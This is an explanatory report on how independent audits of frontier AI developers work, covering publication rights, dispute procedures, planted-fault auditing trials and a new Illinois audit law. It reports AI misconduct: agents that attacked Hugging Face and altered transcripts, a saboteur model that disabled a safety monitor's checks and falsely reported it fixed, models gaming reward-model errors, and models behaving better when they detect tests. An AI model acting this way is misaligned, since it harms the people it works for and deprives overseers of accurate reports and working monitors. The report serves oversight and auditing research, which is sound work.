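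A release condition needs a test, a deadline and a consequence. "OpenAI will continue to improve the safeguards" would be useless because nobody could show that the company had broken it. Under a usable condition, 200 named security firms might have access to the model until 1 March and lose it on that date unless the auditor has confirmed that the repaired safeguards work on new cases. Automatic withdrawal matters because switching off a model that customers depend on is more disruptive than delaying its release.

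A developer that has audited a model for limited release needs new evidence before it opens access to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum explains that tests of models with few users concentrate on sophisticated attackers, while tests of widely available models must also cover what unskilled users could achieve by persisting. For an open-weight model like gpt-oss, the audit has to support full release from the start, because release conditions can't protect the public once people have downloaded the weights and can keep using them.

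Developers can put conditions on internal use too. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. That would give an auditor time to run existing tests, provided that the auditor gets the model at the start and that a bad result extends the wait.

### When a verdict expires

A verdict applies only to the system the auditor tested, and developers often change their systems. New jailbreaks can also make a finding about a model out of date even when the model stays the same. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about access controls and logging to last longer, and findings about how the company makes decisions to last longest. A single expiry date for the whole audit would therefore be too late for some findings and too early for others.

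It is better to attach a date to each finding and list the changes that would cancel it sooner. Charnock and colleagues suggest several events that could trigger a new assessment:

- a large increase in the model's capability, or in the computing power it uses to answer
- access to new tools
- changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions
- a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed

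Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them. An embedded team could check the records for itself.

Anthropic's policy shows how a reviewer's conclusion can become outdated. The company must either keep a safeguard as described in its risk report or record the change, but it will generally disclose the change in the next report, which could be up to six months later. In the meantime, a reader might rely on a reviewer's favourable comments about a safeguard that no longer works in the same way. The developer should tell the auditor about such a change when it happens, and the auditor should be free to withdraw the affected part of its verdict.

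Some changes don't need a full new audit. If a developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, a short rerun of the main tests would probably be enough. The auditor should decide which changes are minor, because the developer will be tempted to describe a large change as minor.

### Taking a finding to the board

An auditor needs to know whom to approach if the managers responsible for a launch reject a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues say that METR's public account of its first assessment at Anthropic describes no formal route for escalating such a disagreement. The gap did little harm because Anthropic acted quickly on some serious faults, but evaluators most need a route when a company is unwilling to act.

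Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors take complaints first to a senior employee, then to the board, and ultimately to government. At Anthropic, the senior employee would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases and so would be hearing complaints about their own decision. Anthropic's procedure for staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy addresses a similar problem by requiring that any report about the officer go to a board member. Outside auditors should have the same direct access to the board.

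The board should hear of the finding before launch, while it can still prevent harm. It needs the auditor's verdict in the auditor's own words, because the launch team might soften it in a summary. It also needs the developer's written answer and an estimate of the consequences of delay. If the directors overrule the verdict, they should record who voted for release and why. Lawyers may resist this, since documents that a company shares with evaluators can end up in court. The record can be short, but without one nobody can later tell whether the directors considered the finding or just approved the launch.

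A board can still be a weak check, because its directors may know little about AI and they share the company's interest in selling the model. Gomez and colleagues say an internal audit function could examine release gates and override controls, among other things. Internal auditors could review the last ten launches, check whether every serious finding reached the board in time, and count how often the directors overruled one. If the directors overruled every serious finding, the presumption against release would have no practical effect.

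If the board overrules a finding and the auditor believes lives are at risk, the auditor's only remaining option may be to report the danger to a government body. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may refuse to host evaluators who can make such reports, at least while assessments are voluntary. The contract should still preserve any legal right to report a danger and name the body that would receive the report, so that the auditor doesn't have to negotiate permission in the week of a launch.

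## Publishing the findings and settling disagreements about them

A board that overrules an auditor has read the findings, but everyone else sees only what the evaluator publishes, and the developer often has some control over that. The kind of control the developer has determines whether readers can still treat the verdict as independent.

### Four rights over a report

People often use "editorial control" for any of four different rights.

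| Right | What the developer can do | Is it compatible with an independent verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Read a draft and point out errors, with evidence | Yes, if the evaluator decides what to change |
| Redact | Remove trade secrets or dangerous detail | Yes, if the grounds are narrow and readers learn whether the cuts matter |
| Approve the text | Refuse any wording it dislikes | No |
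| Block publication | Stop the report from appearing | No |

Letting the developer correct facts makes a report more accurate, since outsiders can easily misread a system they have studied for only a week. Redaction removes some of the evidence but can leave the conclusion intact. However, the grounds for redaction have to be narrow. An evaluator working inside a company learns almost everything from private sources, so a right to remove "non-public information" could let the developer remove almost every finding.

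A favourable report is evidence about a model only if an unfavourable one could also have been published. Suppose an evaluator reports that the safeguards "performed well". If the developer had to approve the text, readers can't tell whether the evaluator believed this or whether it was the harshest wording the developer would accept. This problem can arise even if the developer never refuses anything, because an evaluator who expects a refusal can soften the draft in advance.

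Blocking a report does the most damage when nobody outside knows that the audit took place. The invented audit used earlier to illustrate release decisions flagged 136 of every 1,000 models, 42 of which were faulty. If developers blocked every bad report but announced every audit, an audited model with no published report would have a 31% chance of a serious fault. Now suppose there are as many unaudited models as audited ones, 6% of the unaudited models are faulty, and the public can't tell which models were audited. A model with no published report would then have only a 9% chance of a serious fault (102 faulty models out of 1,136). Developers and evaluators should therefore announce an audit when it begins. METR gave up this protection in its Frontier Risk Report by letting companies withdraw silently.

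### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

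Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate. New evaluators will probably make more mistakes, so Anthropic has good reason to comment on their drafts. That doesn't justify requiring its approval, because evaluators can correct mistakes without giving the company power over the rest of the text.

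OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This policy would be reasonable if the grounds for redaction were narrow, but OpenAI had not always followed it. In the summer pilot that tested OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the company's redactions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

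Existing contracts give developers considerable power over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on firms they work with, but in an AI audit the confidential information may itself be a finding. For example, the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks is a detail of the company's design, but readers can also use it to judge how much the monitor could miss.

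METR's other agreements in 2026 differed widely in how much control companies had over publication. For the Frontier Risk Report, none of the four participating companies could approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account, so readers knew to be careful, but they couldn't tell whether the review had changed anything.

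In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions, which included independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed them, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House accord signed that month did not specify how independent evaluation should work.

### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research published its terms when it began its assessment at OpenAI in November, and Mowshowitz quotes them. Apollo's two reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it supports a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

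These are good terms, and much better than a right of approval. But a developer will rarely describe a cut as an attempt to hide bad news. If Apollo found that a monitor had failed for a month, OpenAI could truthfully say that the details of the monitor were confidential. Somebody would then have to decide how much of the finding to publish without those details.

The terms are stricter about publishing what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a team had switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the logs. If it found no records and OpenAI declined to attest to the statement, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

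Such a rule makes sense because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a second-hand story. But it gives OpenAI some control over findings that only employees can supply. If only three people knew about the monitor, a request for attestation can also expose the person who spoke.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions affect a report long before anyone redacts it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

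They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of these questions, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The company also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

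Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought these limits may have left out the most important events. He told the New York Times, in an article The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. The company said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. A narrow scope can hide more than redaction, because evaluators can't describe events they never examined, even in general terms.

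Access improved during the work, within the agreed scope. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices, and they could request more data but not search the company's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

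The extra visits corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. Cotra said they did not discover the agents' complex way of organising themselves until the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have omitted some of its main subjects or got them wrong.

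The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous", as the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. When the researchers used the model to search for transcripts that the agents had altered, it found 96 but missed several that the researchers knew about. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the researchers didn't notice the model lying about its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected it. A model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's model with its transcripts.

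Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

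OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and Wijk and colleagues changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgment in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the published report isn't flattering to OpenAI. But a wish to keep a company's goodwill would probably show in emphasis and tone, and readers can't compare the drafts. If the researchers had left a dated draft with a third party before OpenAI saw it, someone could have checked whether the edits made the findings seem milder.

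### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Washenko (2026) reported the dismissals on 1 October in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*. A week later, the company and the researchers gave accounts that differ on almost everything that matters to an evaluator.

Korbak, the Hugging Face investigators' main technical contact, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him which statements it objected to or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

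Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

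Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and was unrelated to raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

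Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Employers often keep such details private, and a company that opens its systems to evaluators needs to enforce confidentiality rules. Giving Korbak no written reasons is harder to justify, if his account is accurate. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although Mother Jones noted that the work was narrower than METR had proposed.

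The dismissals could weaken later audits even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the easiest way to stay out of trouble is to tell METR less. The three researchers warned of this chilling effect in their letter.

An audit agreement can reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing which subjects staff may discuss with evaluators and whom to ask about doubtful cases. The developer should promise not to punish anyone for a good-faith conversation within those limits. If it thinks someone has gone beyond them, it should give that person written reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside their management chain. Evaluators can ask several people for the same document so that the request doesn't reveal who mentioned it.

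### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A report that explains how to bypass a safeguard could help attackers before the developer has a fix. Evaluators may also take trade secrets to a competitor. A false accusation can do lasting damage to a company even if the evaluator withdraws it.

Charnock and colleagues add that an embedded assessment may uncover improprieties that create legal risks for the company. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that expects them to lead to lawsuits may stop inviting evaluators, and the public would learn less than it does from redacted reports.

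Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that trade secrets are a serious obstacle. She told the New York Times that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a good argument for access but a weaker one for publication, because safety inspectors can give a regulator details that they would leave out of a public report.

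Secrets and dangerous details justify narrow redactions, and the risk of a false accusation justifies giving the developer a chance to reply. Fear of embarrassment doesn't justify letting the developer approve or block publication. Where a public report needs heavy cuts, the evaluator should be able to give the full version to the developer's board and to a government institute that can keep it confidential, so that someone other than the developer knows what the public version leaves out.

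### A procedure for disputes

The evaluator and the developer should agree on how to settle disagreements before testing begins, when neither knows whom the result will favour. A fair procedure could have five steps:

1. The evaluator sends the developer a complete draft and leaves a dated copy with a neutral reviewer whom both sides have already chosen.
2. The developer has ten working days to reply. It lists any factual errors, with evidence, and gives a reason for each cut it wants, using only the grounds in the contract. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator removes anything dangerous or plainly confidential and publishes.
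3. The evaluator corrects the errors it accepts. Where the two still disagree, the report prints both positions together, with the developer's in its own words and within an agreed length.
4. The neutral reviewer reads any passage whose removal is in dispute and decides within five working days whether to keep it, cut it or replace it with a less detailed version. The reviewer can't change the verdict.
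5. The evaluator publishes the report with a statement on whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redactions are material. The neutral reviewer resembles one suggested in an opinion article in the Financial Express, who would have security expertise and could decide what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. Under that proposal, the report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement.

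The statement on redactions needs to be more specific than the one METR has used. The Frontier Risk Report noted cuts only if METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting details that supported key claims, and neither the summary statement nor the text mentioned these cuts. Auditors would do better to mark every cut where it occurs, give the reason for it, and say whether readers would need the missing material to judge the conclusion.

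Suppose an auditor finds that a safeguard checks only the first part of a long conversation, so malicious requests near the end get through. The developer wants to remove the whole finding because it would help attackers and reveal how the safeguard works. The auditor objects that this would hide why the model failed. The reviewer could allow the wording "fails in some long conversations", withhold the exact length until the developer has fixed the fault or 90 days have passed, and keep the verdict of "not supported". The report would include a note that the length was withheld and that readers can still judge the conclusion without it.

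A suitable reviewer may be hard to find. Judging whether a detail is dangerous takes security expertise, judging whether it is a trade secret may take a lawyer, and neither expert can have ties to the developer or the evaluator. Each extra reader also increases the risk of a leak, so the reviewer should see only the disputed passages and the context needed to understand them. The rest of the dated draft should stay sealed unless someone later questions the edits. If the developer rejects the reviewer's decision, the contract should still let the evaluator publish its verdict and disclose the rejection.

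## Testing whether an audit can find the faults it looks for

Readers of a published audit can't see what the auditor missed. The most direct way to estimate how much an auditor misses is to test it on models whose faults someone else already knows. An organiser plants faults in some models, mixes them with sound ones, and asks the auditor to identify the faulty ones. A miss is a faulty model that the auditor clears, and a false alarm is a sound model that it flags.

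The organiser has to count both catches and false alarms, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a fault. Suppose a trial has ten faulty models and ten sound ones. An auditor who flags seven of the faulty models and one of the sound ones has a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The auditor shouldn't know which models are faulty, or how many, and should have the same time, tools and access as in a real audit. The organiser should also give the sound models some harmless extra training, or the auditor may recognise the faulty ones just from signs of tampering. The auditor should have to name the fault, since a vague suspicion could be a lucky guess.

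### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind trial that Anthropic ran with one faulty model. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the AI systems that grade another model's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and the model exploited these errors even when that made its answers worse.

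Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. They had about a day to look for anything concerning and up to two more days to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed errors and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Total working hours | Found the hidden objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
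| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but used only conversations and the data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations only | Over 70 | No |

All three successful teams found documents about the errors in the training data, although these made up only one in 10,000 of the documents in the main collection. Team 3 never used the model's weights, which suggests that the data mattered more than the weights. But the teams also differed in size and background, and the fourth team came from outside Anthropic. Marks and colleagues think the fourth team could have solved the problem just by talking to the model, because Team 3 had got it to mention a key invented study in conversation.

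The game's results support giving auditors access to training records, but they probably exaggerate the benefit, because a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Three of the four teams succeeded, but this does not mean a catch rate of 75%, because they all examined the same model. The game also included no sound models, so it could not measure false alarms.

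How much access helps also depends on the fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's access. Access to a model's internals mattered most for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. For measuring unequal treatment of two groups, more queries and computing power helped more. Both experiments used small, simple models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to large ones.

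### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. None of the models readily admitted its behaviour. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation it could make up to ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right.

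With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

Some tools that produced useful evidence didn't improve the audit. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, the automated auditor, lowered the agent's success rate to 30.9%, partly because it followed up ideas in the summaries instead of exploring for itself. Agents that could use text completion without the second model's help didn't try it in two thirds of their investigations. To find out whether a new tool helps, a developer therefore has to test the whole audit with and without it.

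AuditBench is more useful for comparing tools than for deciding how far to trust an audit's verdict. The 58.0% score doesn't show how often a real audit would catch a fault, because every model in the benchmark has one. In a real audit, an auditor who made ten accusations and got one right would also raise many false alarms. An agent that always made the same ten guesses could score 36% without examining anything if those guesses happened to cover five of the 14 behaviours.

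### Anthropic's test with saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. They had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, and the other two were benign. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the service was fixed.

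Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human auditor who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

Petri's summary and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also recorded damning behaviour by the other two, but this evidence was easy to miss among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An organiser who tested only the software would have underestimated what this audit could detect, and a developer that later removed the human auditor couldn't rely on the result of a test that included one.

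The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. One gave a false report while acting as a monitor. If the auditor had flagged that model, the flag would have counted as a false alarm even though the fault was real. Organisers should therefore check every alarm before counting it as a mistake.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. The trial is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that sabotages work openly, but little evidence that it can catch one that disguises its sabotage as honest mistakes.

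### How little a small trial proves

Catching three saboteurs out of three sounds conclusive, but a fairly poor audit could do it by luck. If an audit has a catch rate of *c* and its chances of catching each model are independent, it will catch all three with probability *c*³. The lowest catch rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is therefore:

*c*³ = 0.05, so *c* = ∛0.05 ≈ 0.37

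An audit that misses 63% of such saboteurs would still get a perfect score in one trial out of 20. The same calculation for larger trials gives these limits:

| Faulty models, all caught | 95% lower limit on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single miss in ten tests reduces the lower limit on an auditor's detection rate from 74% to 61%. Anthropic's trial provides even less evidence about false alarms, because clearing the only two sound models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

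In the earlier hypothetical release decision, the audit had to catch about 71% of faulty models to justify a launch. To show with 95% confidence that an audit meets that rate, an organiser would need to test it on nine faulty models and see it catch all of them.

Testing the same models repeatedly shows only how consistently the agent finds the faults planted in them. AuditBench ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, but they covered only 14 behaviours, all in models built from the same original model. To learn how well the agent would find other faults, the organiser has to plant more kinds of fault, preferably in different models. Even then, the limits in the table apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the organiser can plant only faults that someone has thought of.

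### Why separate auditors don't remove evaluation awareness

A trial will also overstate the catch rate if the planted faults appear during tests but real ones don't. Evaluation awareness could cause this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's series did best. But a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily look for signs of one unprompted, or change its behaviour if it finds them.

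There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when told it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment measured behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

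Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in roughly comparable real use. Models that correctly identified what the test measured succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that identified it as a test of resistance to malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack. An auditor who saw only the test results might have raised a false alarm.

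Other findings conflict on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo found that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Auditors can't apply one standard correction, so they have to measure the effect on each model.

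Separating auditors from the developer protects their judgment, but it doesn't make their tests more realistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. An auditor will see it misbehave in only 1% of tests. A second auditor with no ties to the developer will see the same 1% if its tests are equally easy to recognise. If both audits find nothing, they provide much less reassurance than they would if the auditors' mistakes were independent.

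Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that if something in a test distinguishes it from real use, behaviour during the test can't show whether a model is always safe or safe only when observed. Using more testers, or more aggressive ones, doesn't solve this by itself.

A separate team may still help if it builds different tests with fewer artificial details. Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use, or examine the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Planted-fault trials should include models trained to behave differently when they recognise a test, a step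 Treutlein and colleagues left for future work.

Discarding tests that the model seems to recognise is only a partial remedy, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running 320 automated audits per model and dropping those in which a judge saw signs that the model was aware of being tested. The report warns that low rates of misbehaviour need careful interpretation.

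Sometimes the right conclusion is that there isn't enough evidence to judge a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### The dispute over current alignment assessments

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough to find dangerous goals. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

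METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. But it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor deciding whether to support a launch wouldn't have that evidence.

Anthropic argued in its report that Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, but METR said it was uncertain whether the model could hide misaligned goals from the assessment. Anthropic later made the same argument about Mythos Preview, while acknowledging that earlier versions of that model had, in rare cases, obscured what they were doing. A trial with models that conceal their faults would be the best way to narrow this disagreement, because the January saboteurs weren't trying to avoid detection and so can't settle it.

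OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the company combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits by AI agents because no single method is enough. OpenAI also said these audits' results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a fault occurs in real use.

### Other checks on reliability

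Back-checks like those in Gujarat, in which a second team repeats some of the tests, can reveal where an audit's results came from error or luck. A second team that designs its own tests can also reveal weaknesses in the first team's methods. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. Competitors have reason to find each other's faults but also to avoid a public quarrel, so an evaluator without a rival product would be a better choice for a formal audit.

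Auditors should also check how often graders agree, but the raw percentage can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two graders each flag five answers out of 100 but only two of the same ones. They agree on 94 answers, including the 92 that neither flagged. If they had flagged five each at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is:

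(0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these graders agree much less than 94% suggests.

Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six AI judges from three companies rated conversations that all came from real use. All six rated the ones generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A sample graded by people might have exposed this shared bias, but adding more AI judges wouldn't have.

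After release, auditors can compare their findings with what goes wrong. For each serious incident, they should record whether the audit tested for that fault and, if so, why the test missed it. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant. A lack of incidents is weaker evidence, because users may not notice or report failures. If the developer held back every model that failed the audit, auditors also can't use incidents to tell how many of those results were false alarms.

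The last check is whether a different evaluator would have reached a different verdict. In AuditBench, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. An agent that could see which concepts were active inside the model identified this in 8 of 16 investigations, so a single audit with that tool would have had about an even chance of finding it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16. An auditor can run a similar check by giving several evaluators the same evidence and having each reach a verdict independently. If they disagree, the auditor should publish how they split and explain which judgments caused the disagreement.

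## What laws and regulators require of audits

Until 2026, developers and evaluators set the terms of AI audits almost entirely by private contract. Legislators are now beginning to decide who may act as an auditor and what the auditor can see. But under the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, auditors check whether a company kept its promises rather than whether its models are safe.

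### Compliance audits and safety audits

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed a set of rules, which may be its own safety framework. A safety audit checks whether a model and its safeguards keep a stated risk acceptably low.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to having two outside teams test each new model for help with biological weapons. Both teams find that the next model gives dangerous help, and the company releases it anyway. If the framework doesn't specify what must happen after a bad result, the company has still complied with it. A company with the same framework that skipped one of the tests would not have complied, even if its model were harmless.

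Compliance audits can still reveal that a company never ran a test it had advertised, and they don't require the auditor to decide how much risk is acceptable. But passing one is weak evidence that the model is safe unless the framework sets strict requirements.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires a compliance audit. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

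Each year, such a developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. That part requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, so the auditor must check whether the developer did what it promised. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether they are strict enough. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the developer reported incidents or protected whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

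The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also doesn't stop an auditor from judging a framework it helped to write, although the report must disclose conflicts of interest.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. Its whistleblower section protects safety staff who report dangers to officials or to certain people inside the company, but doesn't list auditors among those who can receive reports. An engineer who told an auditor about a broken monitor might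 therefore have to rely on another law for protection, which is a serious gap given the dismissals at OpenAI.

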